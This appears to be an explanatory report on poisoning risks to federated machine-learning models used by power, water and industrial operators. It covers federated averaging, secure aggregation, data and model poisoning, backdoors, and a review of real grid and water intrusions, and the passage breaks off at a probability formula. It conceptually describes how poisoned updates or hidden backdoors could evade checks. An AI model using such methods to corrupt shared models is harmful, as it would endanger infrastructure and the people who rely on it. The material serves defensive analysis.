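# Poisoning risks in collaboratively trained models for power grids, water systems and industrial control

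## What does it mean to train a model together, and to poison it?

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices train one machine-learning model without sharing their training data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model. A central server merges these changes into a single model, which everyone then uses. Google researchers McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for mobile phones, so that keyboards and photo apps could improve without anyone's messages or pictures leaving the handset.

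Similarly, operational limits, regulation, commercial rivalry and privacy rules often stop grid companies from pooling raw data, according to Hosseinalipour, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Synergies between Federated Foundation Models and Smart Power Grids*. Household consumption records can show when people are out. Zhang, Rath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Federated Learning for Smart Grid* that owners of small generators fear an intruder could use their operating data against them.

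Every participant contributes to a shared model, so a dishonest participant, or one whose computers an outsider has taken over, can corrupt it for the rest. Researchers call this poisoning.

### The plant and its models

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT that handles email and invoices. NIST, the US standards institute, includes pipeline controls, building ventilation and electronic door locks among its examples in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). In a control loop, the basic unit of OT, a sensor measures something such as the water level in a tank, a controller compares the reading with a target, and a valve or pump makes the correction. When sites are far apart, as on a power grid or a water network, operators supervise them through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition)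 system, control-room software that collects readings from the sites, displays them and sends commands back.

Most machine learning close to the equipment uses fairly modest predictive models, not chatbots. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with agencies from six other countries, places predictive models in a plant's operational layers and large language models in its business offices.

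A forecasting model predicts a quantity such as tomorrow's electricity demand from past readings, the weather and the calendar. An anomaly detector learns a plant's normal behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it.

Engineers commonly score a forecast by its root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared hourly error. It has the same unit as the forecast, and large errors count for more than small ones. Four hourly errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 megawatts average 2 megawatts, but their RMSE is about 2.6. A model with a low RMSE is close most of the time but can still be far off in a particular hour.

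### One round of training

In federated learning, the parties that hold data are called participants, and the server that merges their work is called the coordinator. Participants can range from a household controller to a national utility. They all start with the same model, which here means a long list of numbers called parameters. Training then repeats a cycle of four steps, which Hosseinalipour and colleagues describe using utilities and substations as the participants.

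1. Local training. Each participant runs the current model on its own records, measures the errors and adjusts the parameters to shrink them, usually in several passes.
2. Upload. It sends the changed parameters, the model update, to the coordinator. The records stay where they are.
3. Combination. The coordinator merges the updates by a formula, the aggregation rule.
4. Return. The coordinator sends the merged model to the participants, and the next round starts from there.

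The cycle stops when the model no longer improves or is good enough for its purpose. In the original and still widely used method, federated averaging, the aggregation rule is a weighted average:

w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Here w is the full list of parameters in the new shared model, and w_k is the list participant k has after training on its own data. Participant k holds n_k training records and n is the total over all participants, so n_k / n is participant k's share of the data. The symbol Σ means summing over every participant k.

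Suppose three utilities hold 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 records, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they return values of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 for one parameter, its new shared value is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.4. The coordinator does the same for every other parameter, and there may be millions.

McMahan and colleagues used algebra to explain part of why averaging lists of numbers can produce a working model. If each participant makes just one adjustment, using all its records, the weighted average of those adjustments equals the one that training on the pooled data would have made. If participants do more training locally, the two are no longer exactly equal, but the participants need to communicate less, by a factor of 10 to 100 in the experiments.

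The other part came from a test on handwritten digits. The researchers trained two models on separate samples of 600 images each and then averaged them. The average was useless when the models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full training set than either model alone. This is why step four requires everyone to start from the same parameters each time.

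Some versions, such as the training objective Zhang and colleagues define for a grid, count every participant equally instead of weighting them by dataset size. This choice determines how much each participant can influence the model. Under either rule, each parameter combines contributions from all participants, and they all use the resulting model.

### Same measurements, or the same system

Averaging only works if the participants record the same kinds of data. Two water companies may both log flow, pressure and chlorine level, each on its own network. Their tables would have the same columns but different rows. Training a shared model on data split this way is called horizontal federated learning.

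In vertical federated learning, by contrast, different parties hold different features of the same samples (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2023, *Vertical Federated Learning*). The standard illustration, which goes back to *Federated Machine Learning* (2019), is a bank and an online retailer in the same city that share many customers but hold different facts about each. An industrial counterpart would be a pumping station where the operator records pressures and flows while the electricity supplier records the power the pumps draw. Both sets of records describe the same system and can be matched by timestamp.

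In such a case, each party trains a partial model on its own columns, so there are no copies of one model to average. The parties exchange intermediate results, which are numbers that the partial models compute from the data. *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) includes in its definition that the original data stay with the party that holds them. Often only one party holds the outcomes that the model has to predict. The server, if there is one, gathers the partial results and calculates the prediction error, as *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) explains, though one of the participants can do this instead. Split learning, a closely related method, divides a single neural network into segments and gives them to different parties.

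This difference matters for security. In horizontal learning, several participants influence every parameter, so the coordinator can compare a bad contribution with good ones of the same kind. In vertical learning, a participant may be the only source of its measurements, which leaves the coordinator with nothing similar to compare them with. The weighted average, and most of the research on protecting it, applies to horizontal learning.

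### What the coordinator can see

In both forms, the coordinator receives only the participants' updates, never their training records. Withholding the records is the point of the method, but it also means the coordinator cannot check whether the readings in a participant's dataset are genuine.

Even the update may reveal private information. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) consider a model that predicts the next word in a text message. In common designs, some parameters change only when a certain word occurs, so anyone who inspects a single update can tell which words its sender typed. Zhang and colleagues list the same sort of inference from updates among the threats to a grid.

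The remedy is secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic methods that let the coordinator learn only the sum of the updates, which is all it needs to compute the weighted average. In the basic scheme of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts.

Suppose participants A, B and C have the values 4, 7 and 9, and the secret numbers are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 30 for B and C. A sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74, B sends 7 − 50 + 30 = −13, and C sends 9 − 20 − 30 = −41. None of these figures reveals the participant's original value, but they add up to 20, the sum of 4, 7 and 9.

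The real protocol does this for every parameter, using arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed limit so that each masked value looks completely random. Participants that drop out halfway leave other people's masks uncancelled, so the participants hold encrypted fragments of one another's secrets. Enough of the remaining participants can combine their fragments to rebuild what is missing. The sum is still correct if up to a third of participants drop out.

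The protocol's overhead is manageable. With 1,024 participants, it sends about 1.7 times the data of an unprotected upload. The participants must first round their parameters to whole numbers, but *DisAgg* (2026), a more recent design, reports a negligible loss of model performance from this rounding. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, reports that the server's computation grows with the square of the number of users. This limits each secure sum to hundreds of users, which is enough for a consortium of a dozen utilities.

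The more serious drawback is that the masks hide a corrupted update as well as an honest one. Secure aggregation guarantees that the coordinator gets the correct total of whatever the participants sent, but not that what they sent came from honest training. Bonawitz and colleagues assumed throughout that users follow the protocol and treated the server as the party under suspicion. Defenses that look for an odd update among normal ones need to see individual updates, so protecting privacy makes inspection harder. Google's system is a compromise that sums updates securely within groups and then adds the group totals unmasked.

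### Where poisoning enters, and what it aims at

Poisoning means corrupting training data or model updates so that the trained model behaves wrongly. Early work on federated learning mostly did not address it. McMahan and colleagues mentioned clients that send corrupted updates as a practical issue beyond the scope of their paper, and *Federated Machine Learning* describes horizontal systems as typically assuming honest participants.

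Poison can enter through a participant's data, in which case the participant's software works as intended but some of the records it learns from are false. It can also enter through the update, when a participant sends something other than what honest training on its records would have produced. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks. They note that data poisoning can affect any kind of machine learning, while model poisoning is most common in federated learning, where outside parties contribute to the model directly.

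The remaining place for an attack is the coordinator. Whoever controls it controls the model that goes back to everyone, and comparing participants with one another would not help. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that the method still requires some trust in the server.

Sources differ on whether poisoning has to be deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack, but CISA warns plant operators of "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning", which would include a year of readings from a meter that has drifted out of calibration. The broader sense has some merit for an operator, since a false record does the same damage to the model whether or not anyone intended it.

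An attacker may aim to make the model worse across the board. The literature calls this untargeted or availability poisoning, and calls the attackers Byzantine, after an old computer science problem about generals who cannot trust each other's messages. Vassilev and colleagues observe that this kind of damage tends to show up in ordinary accuracy figures, though it would be better to catch it before the model is in service.

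A backdoor is harder to notice because it makes the model fail only under conditions the attacker has chosen, so the usual scores stay good. The NIST taxonomy has a separate class, targeted poisoning, for attacks that make a model fail on a small number of chosen cases without any special signal in the input. With either attack, a model can pass the operator's acceptance test and still be unsafe in the cases the attacker chose.

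Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning, which takes place during training, from evasion, which takes place afterward. Evasion means feeding false data to a finished model, for example by falsifying the sensor readings that a detector receives while the plant is running. It leaves the model itself unharmed, so the model works properly again once the readings are true. A poisoned model gives wrong answers even to true readings, and in a federated system every participant has a copy of it. To fix it, someone has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

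In a working plant, attacks on training data and attacks on later inputs can overlap. A backdoor, in the NIST taxonomy, involves both. Operators also often retrain anomaly detectors on recent readings because equipment ages and processes change, so a false reading that the plant logs today can become part of next month's training data.

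## Where do power, water and industrial operators use such models?

Many utilities already use machine learning routinely. *Google supersizes PJM VPP*, published by the trade outlet Utility Dive in October 2026, lists maintenance planning and demand forecasting among the jobs utilities give to AI. It also quotes an expert who said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, which would make a poisoned model hard to trace. The evidence for water is only second-hand. The newsletter Inside AquAI cites an April 2026 report by the Water Environment Federation, according to which AI has moved from pilots into frontline operations.

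A utility can train such a model on its own records or buy one. Joint training is much rarer. A limited search of English- and Chinese-language publications found no utility that uses a federated model in daily operation.

Operators come closest to using such models in maintenance. *Federated learning for critical electrical infrastructure* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2026) reports a survey in which 2 of 24 major US electric utilities had piloted a federated program for preventive maintenance. Ghosh and Mittal attribute the low number partly to the separation between utilities' operations and partly to the difficulty of adding the method to old equipment. The survey asked only about maintenance, so it would not have picked up federated demand forecasting.

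Chinese grid companies have been interested in such models for some years, and their staff have proposed uses for them in research papers. *Federated Learning in Big Data Application and Sharing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), by staff of State Grid's customer service center, proposes one federated model for the group's provincial companies. *A Vertical Federated Learning-Based Anomaly Prediction Method for Smart Grid Data* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by employees of a China Southern Power Grid bureau, presents a method for predicting anomalies.

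Almost all other documented uses are experiments with recorded data, simulators or laboratory hardware, so a poisoned federated model could probably affect very few plants today. Operators still have time to decide who will run the coordinator and what it will check.

### Why operators want to train together

According to Ghosh and Mittal, a large power transformer costs $10 million to $15 million to replace and takes 115 to 130 weeks to arrive, so early warning of failure is valuable. But a model can only learn the signs of failure from examples, and serious faults are so rare that any one site records few of them. Examples are even scarcer for new equipment. Few utilities own many clean-air circuit breakers, which don't use the insulating gas SF6, and Ghosh and Mittal expect that a larger group would have to work together to assemble a representative sample.

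A chemical plant runs near the same operating point most of the time, so its records may be long but cover few conditions, as Rittig and Kortmann (2025) note in *Federated Learning from Molecules to Processes*.

Another reason for grid operators to use such models is that an intruder may work across several networks at once. Thwe, Presekal and Ştefanov (2026) point out in *Federated Deep Packet Inspection for Intrusion Detection in Interconnected Power Grids* that traffic can look legitimate at each substation but show the signature of a large attack when someone compares the sites.

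The obvious alternative is to put all the records in one place. Several things stand in the way:

- **Household privacy.** Consumption data are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They also matter to aggregators, companies that bundle many customers and trade electricity on their behalf. Huang, Song and Jing (2025), in *Federated Learning-Based Load Forecasting for Energy Aggregation Service Providers*, explain that an aggregator needs its customers' data to forecast their demand, but the customers are usually unwilling to share them.
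- **Security rules.** *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) names the North American reliability standards for critical infrastructure protection, known as NERC CIP, among the rules that restrict the exchange of infrastructure data. Thwe and colleagues say that data rules make it impractical for European operators to exchange raw OT traffic.
- **Commercial secrecy.** Chemical companies have paid heavily for their process data, which also reveal what they make and how, so Rittig and Kortmann see little prospect of their publishing them.

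A municipal grid company may refuse to send a national operator even the model updates that federated learning requires, according to *Federated Learning for Decentralized Electricity Market Optimization* (2025), a review of the field.

Joint training is attractive because fault data are scarce, but that scarcity also makes a false contribution harder to catch. If only one of twelve utilities has recorded a certain fault, the other eleven have no data to check its records against.

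### Maintenance across imitation utilities

Ghosh and Mittal ran the most detailed experiment on substation equipment. They generated three datasets from sensor measurements to imitate a group of utilities: 5,000 records of high-voltage circuit breakers, 7,500 of large transformers and 1,200 of emergency generators. Each record contains 18 to 32 measurements, such as gas density or oil temperature, and a label for whether the equipment needed maintenance. They divided the records among 10 or 20 simulated participants and trained a small neural network for 150 rounds.

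They scored the results by F-score, which combines two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of the model's warnings that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of real problems that it catches:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

A model with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 has an F-score of about 0.69. The score is 1 for a perfect model and low if either precision or recall is low.

Ghosh and Mittal tested both an even split, in which every participant had a similar mix of cases, and an uneven one, which is closer to reality because utilities own different equipment and see different faults. They compared federated averaging with three variants. Two of these did best. FedProx penalizes a participant's model for drifting far from the shared one during local training. FedBN leaves certain parameters, those that adjust for the scale and spread of the data, with each participant and averages only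 the rest. The scores with 10 participants were:

| Equipment | Averaging, even split | Averaging, uneven split | Best variant, even split | Best variant, uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 (FedProx) | 0.78 (FedProx) |
| Transformers | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.88 (FedBN) | 0.75 (FedBN) |
| Generators | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.85 (FedBN) | 0.82 (FedBN) |

The abstract gives a range of 0.60 to 0.88 for uneven data, but in the detailed results the 0.88 is for the even split, and the best score on uneven data is 0.82. The 0.82 is the better guide to what a real group of utilities might get.

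Even that result may overstate how well the method works, because Ghosh and Mittal added extra "maintenance required" cases to the breaker data to give the model enough to learn from, and real breakers need maintenance less often. The F-scores also compare the federated methods only with one another, not with a model that one utility trained alone, so they do not show how much a utility would gain by joining.

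Their practical advice is relevant to poisoning, although they did not test for it. They tell utilities to agree on units and sampling rates before they start and to train separate models for equipment that works differently. They also list inconsistent sensor calibration between utilities as an obstacle to deployment. This inconsistency could cause the inadvertent poisoning that CISA warns of.

### Forecasts and controllers

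Federated learning suits electricity demand forecasting because the data start out in separate buildings. *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025) trained models on 120 buildings and tested them on thousands of others in three states. A microgrid is a small local network, such as a university campus's, that can run on its own. The researchers left a trial on their campus microgrid for future work. Huang and colleagues came closer to a commercial setting by testing their forecasts on some of a large aggregator's records from a southern Chinese city.

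Portland General Electric and Duquesne Light have projects with the company Utilidata to put Nvidia chips at selected electricity meters, Canary Media reports. One aim is to see how rooftop solar panels, batteries and car chargers affect the local grid. These chips could in principle also train a model on each household's own readings.

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), has tested federated learning for uses other than forecasting. *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services* (2025) describes tests with real-time simulators and hardware in the loop, in which a computer simulates a grid as fast as a real one would change and physical devices respond as if connected to it. The researchers used devices at the customer's end of the network to explore trading in retail electricity markets, controlling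 voltage, and reconfiguring the network to keep it running through disruptions. They also reported that the more complex federated methods are computationally hard to deploy. On its *Genesis Mission* page (2026), NLR mentions federated learning with utilities and industry as part of an earlier AI project on grid operations, but describes this work as a research collaboration.

Shahbaz, Hammad and Farraj (2025), in *An Interpretable Federated Learning Control Framework Design for Smart Grid Resilience*, applied federated learning to controllers that steady a grid after a disturbance. They tested the controllers on the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard computer model of the New England grid with 39 connection points. At moderate levels of control, the controllers stabilized the simulated grid faster than other distributed designs did.

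A corrupted controller would affect equipment more directly than a corrupted forecast would. So far, the evidence for federated control comes only from simulators and laboratories.

### Joint intrusion detection

Thwe and colleagues, most of them at Delft University of Technology, built a detector that uses the content of messages on operational technology (OT) networks to distinguish attacks from normal traffic. They simulated 27 participants, one for each substation in the 39-bus system, and had ten of them train in each round. They aim to support cooperation between national grid operators, but their experiment represented the substations of a single operator.

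How well it worked depended heavily on which attacks each substation had seen:

| Training | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 97.6% | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| Federated, even split | 97.5% | 96% | 83% |
| Federated, uneven split | 95.6% | 52.1% | 58.7% |

In the uneven split, each substation had normal traffic and only two types of attack. Accuracy fell by two points, but recall, the share of attacks detected, fell 35 points below the pooled model's. Accuracy counts every message, so a detector can score well on harmless traffic while missing many attacks. The 97.5% accuracy in the paper's abstract is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform across real operators, whose experience of attacks is bound to differ. Even with evenly divided data, the federated model missed about 17% of attacks, compared with 6% for the pooled one.

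A group led by Yeo Kiat Seng at the Singapore University of Technology and Design worked on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it can no longer respond. Asia Research News describes two prototypes in *Training the grid to spot cyberattacks without seeing your data*. In one, small, cheap Raspberry Pi computers acted as smart meters and sent updates to a workstation. In the other, the group simulated the meters on Amazon's cloud service.

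The best model reached about 97.9% accuracy on the small computers, and the cloud version did about as well. When the group increased the number of simulated devices from 4 to 64, the model learned faster, but communication took up a growing share of the time. The attack traffic came from a public benchmark. Yeo said adoption would first require pilots with real grid data, some of which the group hopes to run with utilities.

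Research on industrial control in general also uses electricity data. In the Chinese study *基于加权联邦学习和神经网络的工控系统入侵检测*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested an intrusion detection method for industrial control systems on power-system datasets. The method adjusts the participants' weights at the start of training to reduce the harm from unequal amounts of data.

### Water and process plants

The search found little on water systems, and no water utility that had tried joint training. *Federated Transformer Model for Water Contamination Detection in Distributed Monitoring Systems* (Kumar, Soni and Upadhyay, 2026) proposes a federated detector for contamination in distribution networks, for the usual reason that utilities keep their sensor data to themselves. The transformer here is a type of neural network, not the electrical device.

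Rittig and Kortmann found only a few applications of collaboratively trained models in the chemical industry. In one, a researcher trained models on process data from several aluminum producers, which slightly improved the predictions. In another, two researchers used federated learning to control two chemical reactors in series without the reactors' models exchanging data.

Rittig and Kortmann added two case studies of their own, in which they simulated several companies with private data. In one, the joint model predicted how liquids behave in mixtures. In the other, it learned how a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point, behaves over time. In both, the joint model was significantly more accurate than the models the companies trained alone, and it could perform about as well as one trained on all the data together. Ghosh and Mittal's F-scores, which also come from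 simulated companies, lack this comparison.

Rittig and Kortmann cite MELLODDY, a project in which ten pharmaceutical companies jointly trained models to predict the properties of drugs and got better predictions than their own models gave. Those models help chemists choose compounds and do not run a plant, but the project shows that competitors can train models together in practice.

### Shared models that need not be federated

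Several large power-sector projects share a model without federated learning. The best known is GridFM, an open project to build foundation models for electricity grids. A foundation model is trained on a large and varied body of data, and its users then train it further for particular tasks, which is called fine-tuning. *Foundation Models for the Electric Power Grid* (2024) set out the idea and a plan for a first version.

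That version was to learn from more than 300,000 solved optimal power flow problems, according to Enlit World's *Grid foundational models emerging*. Solving such a problem means finding the best way to run a grid within its physical limits. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec planned to fine-tune the open model for its own purposes. The project shares software and a trained model, and a utility can keep its data and its fine-tuned version to itself. GridFM also offers a program that generates artificial grid data, so developers can start without any utility's records.

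Federated training is an optional addition, and Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago leads that work. Its open-source software, APPFL, has been available since 2022 and can add noise to the updates or encrypt them. In *Keeping Data Private While Learning Together*, Argonne mathematician Kim (2025) presented a test on the electricity use of 42 buildings in California, Illinois and New York. A model that kept some of its layers specific to each building had the lowest errors. Kim described federated training of the grid models themselves as the immediate next step and industry-wide adoption as a long-term one. A Department of Energy summary, *GridFM*, also lists the grid models as a use case for Argonne's project, with IBM, Hydro-Québec and an association of US rural electric cooperatives as partners. Hosseinalipour and colleagues surveyed the field later in 2025 and found federated foundation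 models still unexplored in power grids.

GridFM received more funding in 2026, when the Department of Energy chose Brookhaven National Laboratory to lead a three-year, $14.2 million project that aims to simulate a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours. The laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* lists Con Edison, National Grid, Alabama Power and New York's grid operator among the partners. In the wider GridFM initiative, utilities provide operational data and experience, while researchers and technology companies provide expertise and computing power.

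The Open Power AI Consortium, launched by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), is broader and less technical. Utility Dive lists Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Company, Korea Electric Power and Saudi Electricity among its founding members. The consortium shares AI models and datasets for the power sector, example uses, and a controlled test environment. Its first models are generative, and EPRI developed them with Nvidia and Articul8. Members can take part by contributing data, attending meetings or giving money.

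Neither project requires participants to send model updates, so an attacker would target the shared dataset or the published model rather than the weighted average. A fault in the dataset or the model could reach every utility that builds on it.

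## Has any known intrusion poisoned a utility's model?

None of the best-documented intrusions is a confirmed case of model poisoning. Since 2015 intruders have blacked out parts of Ukraine, reprogrammed controllers at American water utilities, disabled equipment at Polish wind farms and spent years inside the networks of US infrastructure companies. Investigators have described in detail what the intruders broke, erased and copied, but have not reported that anyone altered a forecasting model, an anomaly detector or the data used to train either.

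This record covers only major campaigns. Companies keep many break-ins quiet, and two of the cases below became public only about seven and thirteen months after they happened. Investigators would also miss a poisoned model if they never examined it.

| Campaign | What the intruders reached | Time inside | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 23 December 2015 | Control systems of three regional power distributors | Six months or more | About 225,000 customers without power for several hours |
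| Ukraine, 17 December 2016 | A transmission substation near Kyiv | Unclear | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | High-voltage substations of one energy company | Since February or earlier | None, because defenders stopped the attack |
| Ukraine, 10 October 2022 | A substation's control system | Up to three months | A power outage during a wave of missile strikes |
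| Volt Typhoon, US, disclosed in 2023 and 2024 | Mostly office networks of energy, water, transport and communications operators | Five years or more at some victims | None reported |
| Unitronics controllers, US, from November 2023 | At least 75 controllers, some of them at water utilities | Unclear | Some water systems temporarily went back to manual operation |
| Poland, 29 December 2025 | More than 30 wind and solar farms, two heat and power plants, a manufacturer | Three weeks at some farms, possibly nine months at the larger plant | Loss of remote control at the farms, a brief turbine shutdown at the smaller plant |
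| Iranian-affiliated campaign, US, since March 2026 | Controllers and operators' displays in water, energy and local government | Unclear | Disruption and financial loss in a few cases |
| US water systems, July 2026 | More than 100 internet-connected systems | Unclear | Pressure changes, boil-water notices, manual operation |

### Blackouts in Ukraine

Ukraine has the clearest cases of hackers cutting off the public's electricity. In December 2015 they disconnected substations at three distribution companies, and crews had to drive out and restore power by hand. About 225,000 customers were affected, according to a US government team that visited afterward. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over a series of attacks that included this one and another near Kyiv in 2016.

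Researchers call the GRU unit Sandworm and also blame it for both 2022 attacks. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, stopped the first in April with help from the security company ESET. The second caused an outage in October, and the security company Mandiant published its account of the attack in November 2023.

In all four cases the intruders reached computers that control the grid. They switched equipment off or tried to, and they used or prepared software that destroys files. Erasing a company's records is not an attempt to mislead a model that learns from them, but it can remove the traces of any subtler tampering that happened earlier.

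### Volt Typhoon's long stay

Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to the Chinese state, has caused no reported physical damage. In February 2024 CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and allied agencies reported that the group had had access to some victims' office networks for at least five years. They judged that it was positioning itself to disrupt operational technology in a crisis. The security company Dragos later described one victim, the electricity and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, where the intruders stayed for more than 300 days and took information on operating procedures and the layout of the grid.

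A stay of that length matters for poisoning because it would span many rounds of retraining. Access to office networks matters too, because utilities often copy plant readings there from the control network for analysts, and a forecasting model may learn from those copies. A group with years of access to such a network may have had a chance to reach the training data.

But the length of the intruders' stay shows only that they had a chance to tamper. The published accounts describe them reading files, not changing them. Intruders on an office network may not be able to reach the stored readings, or may be able to read them but not alter them. Tampering also seems less likely because the intruders apparently wanted to keep their access for years, which gave them good reason not to change things that someone might notice.

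Long access definitely makes cleanup harder. Going back to an earlier version of a poisoned model works only if operators know which version is clean. They can use last month's copy after a weekend break-in, but after a five-year one they may have no model or training records from before the intruders arrived. They would then have to check the records against another source, such as billing meters or a neighboring grid operator's readings, even without any sign of tampering.

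### The Unitronics controllers

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves according to a program its owner has loaded. In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers began attacking PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI and six other US agencies, is the fullest recent account of this group and its successors. It ties the group to the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and counts at least 75 compromised devices, including one at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The US Environmental Protection Agency wrote in March 2026 that such intrusions had forced some water systems to return temporarily to manual operation.

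The attackers replaced the owners' programs with their own. The agencies were still observing the malicious code when they updated their advisory in July 2026, more than two and a half years after the campaign began. A PLC program is fairly easy to check, since the owner can compare it with a backup and any unexplained difference is suspicious. Model parameters change every time someone retrains the model, and in every round of federated learning, so there is no fixed copy to compare them with. If a foreign program can survive on a controller for that long, a corrupted model could probably survive longer.

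### Poland, December 2025

The Polish attack took place on 29 December 2025, in freezing weather and snowstorms. A month later, Poland's national computer emergency team compared it to arson in CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The intruders damaged controllers at the points where more than 30 wind and solar farms connect to the grid. Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. The team said the grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped.

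On the same day, the intruders tried to destroy data at a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. Security software blocked the attempt and the heating stayed on. The intruders also attacked a manufacturing company, which CERT Polska considered an opportunistic target.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) first disclosed the attack on a second plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attack stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. Operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and customers kept their heat. Investigators took more than three months to work out how the intruders had done it.

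Of these sites, the larger plant is the most relevant to poisoning. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes suspicious activity there from March to July 2025 and again late in the year. The intruders were particularly interested in industrial automation and stole sensitive information about the plant's operations. The investigators could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both periods of activity, so there may have been one nine-month intrusion or two shorter ones. The intruders were active at some of the wind and solar farms by 8 December, three weeks before the damage.

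An anomaly detector retrained during 2025 would have learned from data recorded while intruders were present. CERT Polska reported theft and destruction but did not report any change to a model or its data. It also reported that the destruction had prevented it from recovering complete logs from any of the compromised network devices at the farms. Without complete logs, investigators can establish much of what the intruders did but cannot easily rule out other actions.

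Attribution is also uncertain. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely overlapped with that of a group called Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which had an established interest in the energy sector but no publicly known history of destructive attacks. It also found similarities to Sandworm's software but considered them too weak to settle who was responsible. Rescana, a security vendor, says in its summary, *CERT Polska Report*, that Dragos and ESET suggest Sandworm may have been involved. Rescana links Static Tundra to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, so the dispute is about which Russian agency was responsible.

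### The campaigns of 2026

The Iranian-affiliated campaign that began in March 2026 came closest to the data that models learn from. The FBI and its partner agencies reported that intruders had changed control programs and manipulated the data on operators' screens at water, energy and local government organizations. In some cases they had also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone knowing. At one victim, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits.

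False data on a screen can mislead an operator immediately, but they poison a model only if they also enter the plant's stored records and someone later trains on them. The agencies reported manipulation of displays and did not describe any effect on stored records. A plant whose displays were manipulated, and which retrains its anomaly detector on its own history, should find out whether the false data reached its records and leave the affected period out of the training data if it cannot tell.

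The same applies to control programs. A detector trained on months of data from a controller running outside its safe limits could learn to treat those readings as normal, even if the intruder did not know the detector existed. This would be inadvertent poisoning as CISA uses the term.

The attacks on US water systems that summer were more widespread and less subtle. In an alert on 30 July, CISA (2026) reported a significant increase in attacks on water-sector controllers. Attackers had locked operators out, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The victims included more than 30 community systems in Minnesota, and investigators had not publicly attributed those attacks at the time, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* said officials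 suspected hackers backed by Iran.

CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers had targeted in July, in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The headline refers to utilities, but CISA counted systems, and a single utility can have several. CISA also stated that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. That is hard to reconcile with the boil-water notices in its July alert, unless it meant disruption on a larger scale. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes the notices as precautions that officials took in towns where hackers had affected water pressure.

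Britain may have had a more serious case. Sabin cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a power plant, which then shut down for four days. The incident did not affect the wider power supply, and the type of plant and the devices involved are not public. A security executive told Sabin, with medium confidence, that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. Until an official account appears, the case is little evidence for or against poisoning.

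### Hypothetical, or unnoticed?

This record can reasonably be read as showing that poisoning a utility's model is still only a laboratory risk. Hardly any utility has a federated model to poison. Intruders with access to a controller also have more direct options, since someone who can stop a turbine gains little by corrupting a forecast. Many of these attackers also seem to want attention, which a slightly worse demand forecast would not attract. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that infrastructure attracts state-backed hackers because even small disruptions can have highly visible consequences.

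The other reading is that nobody would have noticed a poisoned model. Investigators usually start from something visible, such as a dead controller, a locked screen or a stolen password, and work backward. A poisoned model instead produces a bad forecast or fails to sound an alarm, and both often happen for innocent reasons. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that investigators compared training records with an independent source or tested a model for hidden failures.

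How much the absence of cases should reassure anyone depends on how likely an investigation is to find one. If each poisoning has a probability d of coming to light, and k of them have happened independently of one another, the probability that none is known is:

P = (1 − d)^k

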